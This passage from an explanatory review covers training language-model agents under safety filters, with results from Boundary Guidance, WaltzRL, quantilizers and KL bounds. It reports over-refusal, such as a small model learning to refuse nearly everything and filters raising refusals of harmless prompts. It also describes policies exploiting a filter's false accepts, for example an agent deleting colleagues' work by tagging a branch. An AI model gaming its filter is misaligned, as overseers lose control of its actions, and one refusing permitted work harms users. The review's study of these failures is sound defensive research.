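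With S2C's filter, about one game in ten still included a violation. A violation lost the game, so the policy, like the car's, had little incentive to exploit the filter's mistakes. In trials against a person, the robot scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten defences. The best alternative scored in five and defended successfully in six, a difference too small to establish much.

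The filters in FAITH and S2C learned from large amounts of simulated experience. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) starts with only a definition of failure and an initial set of recorded data. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains an ensemble of models to predict what each action will do, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The filter must keep the system away from failures and situations where this uncertainty is high. The policy then collects data inside the permitted region, the models improve, and the next filter can permit a larger region.

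Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to balance a pole while travelling to a target, and on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten runs of each. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with the alternatives, and the cart failed at most once per run. Among the safe methods, its return was the highest on the cart and about equal to the best on the walker, but an unfiltered method that used the same kind of predictive model had a higher return on both. The experiments do not show how much of that difference was an unavoidable result of staying safe and how much came from blocking safe actions.

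At least some of the lost performance can come from needless blocking. Dyna-SAuR normally penalises its filter for being restrictive. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty for the cart, the filter still prevented failures, but the return fell. On the walker, the region of low model uncertainty grew less than for the cart, and performance stopped improving. The researchers consider this a limitation of the method in systems with many variables, and an agent that works on a company's servers has far more variables than a walker.

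### What robots have that language models lack

Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter depended on a simulator that could predict the result of an action, a failure set that a program could check, and a stop known to be safe. Language models usually lack at least one of these.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this kind for language-model agents in settings with a simulator and a clear failure set. In one, the agent read a text description of a road and steered a simulated car. In another, it had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. The failure set contained outcomes, such as a collision or a cart over budget, so the filter never had to judge whether the agent's words looked dangerous. A small, one-billion-parameter language model learned to predict failures and choose actions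 that avoided them.

In the shopping task, this filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training, did equally well. In the driving task, the filter rarely blocked an action from which the car could still have recovered, and its false-reject rate was close to that of a least-restrictive filter. But it identified only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to rescue the car. These false accepts would give a policy trained against the filter many errors to find. Pandya and colleagues did not train the driving agents against the filter, so their results do not show whether a policy would find them.

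They also tested a more conventional filter, which blocked any action it predicted would cause an immediate collision. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because blocking an action ended the simulation before the car could crash. A real car would have kept moving. Adding a policy for steering out of danger did not help much, because the filter often detected the danger only when the car was already outside the safe set.

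The general case is much harder, as the branch-cleaning agent shows. A developer can run the agent's command on a copy of the repository and see which branches disappear, but can't tell from the copy whether a colleague still needed one of them. To assess a paragraph of advice, a simulator would have to predict what the reader did next. Pandya and colleagues call the lack of simulators with reliable safety outcomes an open problem for many kinds of agent.

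The failure set is no easier to write down. A program can compute the distance to a wall or the total of a shopping cart, but no value on the server shows whether somebody still needs a piece of work. The requirement that a safe action can never lead to failure is also hard to apply. Robot engineers can make it workable by stating the conditions the machine will operate in and ruling out failure only under those conditions. But almost any useful answer to a stranger has some tiny chance of contributing to harm, so an equally strict definition for a chatbot might leave refusal as the only safe action.

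Language models often have a safe way to stop. Refusing to delete a branch leaves it where it was, although an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Once the simulated car has stopped, the filter can be sure that the proposal caused no harm, but stopping gives less assurance with a language model. An agent can stop immediately after a deletion, and the harm may still appear three weeks later, when a colleague returns from holiday.

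Some parts of an agent's work come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Version-control software can check exactly whether the main code already contains everything on a local branch. A filter can use this check instead of estimating whether deleting the branch would lose work. It can then be strict about these deletions without blocking safe ones, and the policy has no error to exploit, even with further training. For deletions on the shared server, no such check can determine what the agent's colleagues still need.

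## Training the policy so that it does not press on the filter

Even if a filter makes mistakes, its developer can control how strongly training pushes the policy to exploit them. This depends partly on the reward for a rejected proposal and partly on how far the developer lets training move the policy from its starting behaviour. The developer can also retrain the filter on the policy's latest actions, so that the policy can't exploit any mistake for long.

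### The reward for a rejected proposal

According to the ideal formula for training, the reward for a rejected proposal does not change the odds of a false accept relative to a safe accepted action. But it does affect how often the policy makes proposals that end harmlessly. Suppose that 90% of an untrained branch-cleaning agent's proposals are deletions that the filter blocks, 9.9% are questions to the user, and 0.1% are server deletions that the filter misses. A question earns 0.15, a missed server deletion earns 1, and β is 5. (All these figures are invented.)

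| What happens to a blocked proposal | Share of missed server deletions after training |
|---|---|
| The agent draws again until a proposal passes, and trains only on what passes | 41% |
| The agent loses 1 | 41% |
| The system asks the user instead, for the usual 0.15 | 7% |
| The same, plus a confidence bonus, if the filter scores the server deletion at 0.4 | 0.9% |
| The same, plus a confidence bonus, if the filter scores the server deletion at 0 | 7% |

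The third row uses the neutral fallback, which is how Oh and colleagues train under a filter. Most of the agent's proposals there are still deletions that the filter blocks and replaces with questions. A penalty makes those proposals rare, but because the agent rarely asked questions before training, much of the probability moves to the server deletion instead. Resampling has almost the same effect as the penalty, because it removes blocked proposals from training.

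The choice between the penalty and the neutral fallback matters less when the agent has a good safe alternative. If the 9.9% were clean-ups that earned 0.6, the final share would be 7% with the penalty and 4% with the neutral fallback. The penalty also trains the agent to stop wasting time on proposals that the filter will block.

The bonus in the last two rows is |*t* − 0.5|, where *t* is the filter's score and 0.5 is the threshold. It rewards proposals that the filter scores near 0 or 1. The bonus cuts the share of missed server deletions by a factor of seven if the filter scores them near 0.5, but has no effect if the filter scores them as clearly safe.

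### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to be rejected less often tends to leave its outputs just below the filter's threshold, where a small error in the score can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Their training method, Boundary Guidance, therefore gives the generator a bonus for moving away from the threshold in either direction.

Let *U₀*(*t*) be the average value of showing an output that scores *t*, and *U₁*(*t*) the average value of rejecting it. Ball and Haupt assume that *U₀* never rises with *t* and *U₁* never falls, and that the developer has set the threshold τ where the two are equal. The system's value is then

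*U*(*t*) = max{*U₀*(*t*), *U₁*(*t*)}.

Below τ, *U*(*t*) is at least *U₀*(*t*), which is at least *U₀*(τ). Above τ, *U*(*t*) is at least *U₁*(*t*), which is at least *U₁*(τ). Since *U₀*(τ) and *U₁*(τ) are equal, *U*(*t*) is never lower than its value at the threshold.

For example, if a calibrated filter's loss is 99 for a false accept and 1 for a false reject, the best threshold is 0.01. An output with that score has an expected loss of 0.99 whether the filter passes or rejects it. The expected loss is only 0.099 for an output that scores 0.001, and 0.1 for one that scores 0.9, because the filter rejects the latter and is probably right.

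The full reward in the experiments was *u* + |*t* − 0.5|, where *u* is a usefulness score from a separate reward model and *t* comes from the guard model Llama Guard 2. Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and the rest were mostly ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 then scored the outputs that passed the filter, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. Blocked outputs counted as harmless and unhelpful, so the harmfulness score reflects only false accepts, weighted by severity.

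The table gives helpfulness followed by harmfulness, with the filter in place throughout.

| Model | Untrained | Trained for usefulness only | Usefulness and margin | Margin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 |
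| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 |

Compared with the untrained models, Boundary Guidance reduced harm in all four cases and did not significantly reduce helpfulness in any. The margin term moved scores toward 0 or 1, as intended. On jailbreaks, for example, the share of the 7B model's outputs that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 87% to 97%.

The results are less favourable when compared with models trained only for usefulness than with untrained models. Adding the margin term clearly reduced harm on Gemma but made almost no difference on the 7B model. On the 14B model it reduced helpfulness with no significant change in harm, and the 0.5B model became less helpful and, if anything, slightly more harmful. Much of the improvement over the untrained models may therefore come from the usefulness reward.

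Training on the margin alone, which Ball and Haupt call the guard-only setup, worked about as well on the three larger models. But the 0.5B model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal scores close to 0, so it earns almost the whole bonus on any prompt. The larger models' ordinary answers already earned nearly as much, so the bonus probably did little to change them. The smallest model began with more borderline answers to jailbreaks, and its refusals may have spread from those prompts to all the others.

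The helpfulness results depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the margin-only models instead of GPT-4.1, its scores also showed less harm in all four, but they showed higher helpfulness only for the 14B model and lower helpfulness for the other three. Helpfulness also fell when Ball and Haupt replaced Llama Guard with weaker guard models. Each setup had a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

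A margin bonus needs adjusting for a conservative filter. With the threshold τ at 0.05, a bonus of |*t* − τ| gives at most 0.05 to a clearly safe output and up to 0.95 to a clearly unsafe one, so it would mostly teach the policy to propose outputs that the filter rejects. Ball and Haupt's theorem does not require the bonus to treat both sides of the threshold equally, because it establishes only that value rises with distance on each side. A developer could scale the two sides separately, or reward distance only on the safe side.

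Rewarding clearly unsafe outputs is risky in any case. In another experiment, Ball and Haupt rewarded more blatantly unsafe answers to prompts that the guard model classified as unsafe, hoping that the filter would catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's outputs, compared with 33, but harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The model had unlearned its refusals, and the filter did not catch everything. One answer that got through began with an apology, then listed illegal online communities and explained how to join them anonymously.

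### Where the filter is confidently wrong

Boundary Guidance relies on the filter being more accurate far from its threshold than close to it. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that in very high-stakes settings, current classifiers may not be accurate enough even far from the threshold. For example, if a command deletes a colleague's work by tagging a branch and the filter scores it at 0.0001, the policy receives almost the full bonus.

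The bonus can even favour such an error over useful safe work. Suppose the agent could instead back up the unmerged branches and then delete them, which is safe but scores 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the tagging command gets a bonus about 0.08 larger. At β = 25, this difference multiplies the odds of the tagging command relative to the safe clean-up by about seven, on top of any advantage from the task reward.

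The theorem does not rule this out, because it describes outputs from a fixed policy, and training changes the policy. Before training, perhaps one in 10,000 of the commands that score below 0.001 is harmful, so low scores indicate safety. If training makes the tagging command common, 40% of the commands with such scores might be harmful. Passing one of them could then be worse than passing a command that scores just under the threshold, which would violate the assumption that *U₀* never rises with *t*. A developer can check for this by labelling a sample of the trained policy's lowest-scoring outputs, but would miss the problem by looking only at borderline cases.

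### Limiting how far the search can go

A developer can also limit how much training or selection raises the probability of any action, without knowing which actions are false accepts. Let *p* be the fraction of the starting policy's accepted actions that are false accepts. Three common limits give very different guarantees for the same *p*.

Best-of-*n* sampling among accepted actions can choose a false accept only if at least one of the *n* draws is a false accept. If each draw is independently a false accept with probability *p*, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*.

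A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's actions by reward, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks from it at random. Each kept action becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. If false accepts had a total probability of *p* under the starting policy, they have at most *p*/*q* under the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design as an alternative to systems that always choose the action with the highest expected reward. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash.

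The usual limit in reinforcement learning is on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Let *P* be the trained policy's share of false accepts. Sorting actions into "false accept" and "everything else" cannot increase the divergence, so

KL ≥ *P* ln(*P*/*p*) + (1 − *P*) ln[(1 − *P*)/(1 − *p*)].

The right-hand side equals *P* ln(1/*p*) + (1 − *P*) ln[1/(1 − *p*)], minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. The middle term is never negative and the entropy is at most ln 2. Therefore

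*P* ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/*p*).

The next table uses the rate of 3 in 100,000 that Ziegler and colleagues estimated for their first injury filter. The table's last column gives the average gain in reward, in standard deviations, if the starting policy's rewards follow a normal distribution.

| Limit | KL from starting policy | Most false accepts possible | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | up to 3.6 | 0.3% | 2.5 |
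| Quantilizer, top 1% | 4.6 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| KL of at most 1 | up to 1 | 16% | 1.4 |

The policy with the tightest KL limit has the weakest guarantee and the smallest gain. KL is an average, so most of a policy's behaviour can stay almost unchanged while one kind of action becomes thousands of times more likely. The 16% is slightly too high because the derivation rounds, but a KL of 1 still allows about 13%. To guarantee at most 0.3% by limiting KL alone, a developer would have to keep it below about 0.011, which would leave the policy almost untrained. These are worst cases, and a policy approaches them only if false accepts earn more reward than nearly everything else.

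Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that KL can also be misleading for best-of-*n*. They prove that the formula Gao and colleagues and many others used for it, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true KL when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice. But with only two possible answers, equally likely under the original policy, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

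They also prove that a best-of-*n* answer beats a fresh answer from the starting policy at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 99.0% for *n* = 100. If no two answers have the same reward, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 wins 99.5% of the time. This small lead follows from a result explained in *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post that reviews Taylor's results. If no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the starting policy, no other policy can earn more reward than a quantilizer.

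These limits apply to safe actions too. If the starting policy finds an excellent way to tidy the repository only once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 and the quantilizer will each use it about 1% of the time. A fully trained policy could use it every time. The loss is small if good safe actions are already common and large if the developer wants the policy to discover something new. Sampling 100 answers for every one used also takes a lot of compute. Some developers avoid this by training a model to imitate best-of-*n* outputs, but repeating the process weakens the guarantee. Two rounds with *n* = 100 can make an action 10,000 times as likely, which raises the limit from 0.3% to 30%.

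### Choosing how much to select

For any hidden harm, a quantilizer's expected loss is at most 1/*q* times the starting policy's expected loss, *k*. A developer who knew *k* could choose the *q* that maximises the average reward of the top fraction *q* of the starting policy's actions, minus *k*/*q*.

Suppose 1% of the agent's accepted proposals have a reward of 0.7, the next 19% have 0.6 and the rest have 0.1. A false accept reduces the value by 100, which makes *k* 0.003. Imitating the starting policy (*q* = 1) has a guaranteed value of about 0.20. Drawing from the top 20% raises this to 0.59, but drawing from only the top 1% lowers it to 0.40. The visible reward still rises from 0.605 to 0.7, so a developer who watched only the reward would choose the worse setting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point, that a developer can keep adjusting this setting for better performance until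 the system fails, possibly suddenly.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trusted starting distribution comes from and how to estimate its error. Using the top of Ziegler and colleagues' confidence interval would raise the limit for best-of-100 to 0.7%. The share of accepted continuations that contain an injury also varies between prompts. If it is one in 1,000 for a sword fight, best-of-100 could choose a continuation with an injury about 10% of the time.

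Even an accurate *p* covers only one decision. An agent limited to a 0.3% chance of a bad deletion per action could still make at least one in 26% of hundred-action tasks, if the limit held independently at every step. The limit may not hold, because an unusual early action can lead to situations where false accepts are more common. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for finding such a policy, under an assumption about how the hidden costs of different decisions are related.

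The guarantee depends on the random choice. *When to use quantilization* considers agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for actions improbable under the starting distribution. These agents usually settle on one action, and if that action is a false accept, they choose it every time. The post also notes that Taylor's guarantee assumes the reward can leave out harms but not benefits. If hidden effects could be arbitrarily good as well as bad, only imitation would keep a guarantee.

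A commenter on the post suggests another way to weaken the search. Teachers whose pay rises with every mark have a reason to teach to the test. If they only have to reach a fixed mark, good teachers can do it without teaching to the test. A developer could cap the branch-cleaning agent's reward at 0.6, so that deleting everything on the server would earn no more than a safe clean-up. Training would then not favour the false accept over the safe clean-up, at any β. But the agent would have no incentive to tidy more than 60% of the branches, and the cap would not help in a repository where every safe action earned less than 0.6.

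### Retraining the filter on the policy's own outputs

Training that makes a false accept common also makes it easy to find. A developer would need more than a million labels to find 40 false accepts if their share is 3 in 100,000, but only 100 labels if training has raised it to 40%. The developer can add these labeled examples to the filter's training data, retrain the filter, and train the policy again under the new filter.

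Suppose each retraining removes 90% of the remaining false accepts, and the policy then trains to the same β*D* of 10. The share of false accepts after training falls from 40% to 6%, then to 0.7%, then to 0.07%. But if β*D* also rises by 2.3 each round, because the policy trains for longer or finds errors that earn more reward, the share stays at 40%, so the cycle converges only if the filter improves faster than β*D* grows.

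Repeated rounds of retraining the filter and the policy can also fail to converge. If the developer retrains the filter only on the latest outputs, the filter may learn to block scheduled deletions but forget what it had learned about tagging, and the policy can then return to tagging. Keeping the old examples in the training data makes this less likely. Redwood Research kept the failures from each round of its adversarial training, and its final classifier seems to have forgotten little.

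As false accepts become rarer, each round needs more labels to find them. Finding 40 takes about 6,000 labels once their share has fallen to 0.7%, and about 60,000 at 0.07%. The filter therefore gets the fewest new examples when the remaining errors are rare and perhaps unusual.

### Training the policy and the judge together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this shortage in *The Alignment Waltz* when they trained two models together using their method, WaltzRL. One model, the conversation agent, answers a user. The other, the feedback agent, labels the answer as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal or satisfactory, and suggests how to revise it if it is not satisfactory. Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B.

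In one example, a user asked about legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the conversation agent refused. An ordinary filter could only have let the refusal stand, but the feedback agent called it unnecessary and suggested a general explanation of blind trusts and offshore accounts. The revised answer gave that explanation and advised the user to consult a tax professional.

The conversation agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. WildGuard, the open guard model that Lee and colleagues also used, labels the answers. The feedback agent's main reward is based on how much the revision improves on the first answer. Before weighting, advice that turns a bad answer into a good one gets 1, and advice that does the reverse gets −1. This reward counts only if the feedback agent's own labels agree with WildGuard's. Without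 that condition, the agent's advice was still useful, but its labels became less accurate.

Late in joint training, most first answers were satisfactory, which left the feedback agent few bad ones to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the feedback agent first, with the conversation agent frozen and an extra reward for correct labels. They then trained both agents and removed the extra reward, so that the feedback agent would not learn to label everything satisfactory.

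The next table gives averages over three sets of attack prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that sound sensitive.

| System | Harmful answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Both agents, without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
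| Conversation agent trained alone, with the same filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Adding the filter reduced harm but increased refusals, especially for the trained model, which had refused less without it. WaltzRL had the lowest rates of both. The advice itself seems to have mattered, especially for refusals. When given a standard sentence based on the correct labels instead, the untrained conversation agent still refused 16.6% of harmless prompts. The trained feedback agent intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, so it added little delay.

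Joint training improved the policy's answers much more than it improved the feedback agent that judged them. Before the joint stage, the feedback agent correctly labelled 71.4% of answers to one set of attacks and 58.3% of answers to one set of harmless prompts. Afterwards, it correctly labelled 70.1% and 60.6%. The answers had changed and may have become harder to label, so the feedback agent could have improved more than these figures show. But the figures are no evidence that the policy and the feedback agent had made each other much more accurate.

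Both models can also be rewarded when WildGuard misses harm in a revision. The conversation agent earns its full reward, and the feedback agent can earn one for the improvement. The feedback agent sometimes wrote out an ideal answer for the conversation agent, so in principle it could pass on harmful wording that WildGuard misses. Zhang and colleagues do not report this happening. A filter meant to catch the policy's exploits should probably be rewarded only for correct decisions, regardless of how they affect the policy's score.

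### A judge that takes no part in training

WildGuard supplied both the training labels in WaltzRL and the measurements of harm and refusal in the table. A fall in harmful answers could therefore mean that the answers became safer, or that both models learned what WildGuard misses. The second explanation is plausible because, in Lee and colleagues' experiments, more harm got past WildGuard after training according to one of the two outside judges. WaltzRL's results may well be genuine, since the conversation agent was not rewarded for helping with harmful requests, but confirming them would require a judge that was not used in training.

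When a developer repeatedly retrains the filter and the policy, the filter's rejection rate doesn't show whether the cycle is converging, because it falls both when the policy learns to act safely and when it learns to exploit the filter. The filter's accuracy on the previous round's exploits doesn't show this either, because the next policy will look for different ones. To find out, the developer can train the policy fully against the latest filter, then have an independent judge check a sample of what the filter accepted.

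People could label a random sample of accepted actions. If they find no harm in 1,000 of them, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of accepted actions are harmful, provided the labels are right. That would reveal a rise from 0.003% to several per cent, but it wouldn't confirm that the share was still 0.003%. For the branch-cleaning agent, the labellers would also need to know what happened to the repository later, because a tagging command looks harmless until the overnight script runs.

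Using a second model as the judge is cheaper, but guard models share many errors. Ball and Haupt's two judges also disagreed about whether two of the four margin-only models had become less helpful. A model judge is more useful if it has information the filter lacks, such as the state of the server a day later.

A held-out judge gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose between training runs, but the best-of-*n* bound limits how quickly this happens. If one run in 1,000 would fool the judge, a developer who trains 20 policies and keeps the one the judge rates highest has at most a 2% chance of keeping such a run. If the developer uses the judge's labels in the next round of training, the bound no longer applies and the developer needs a new judge.
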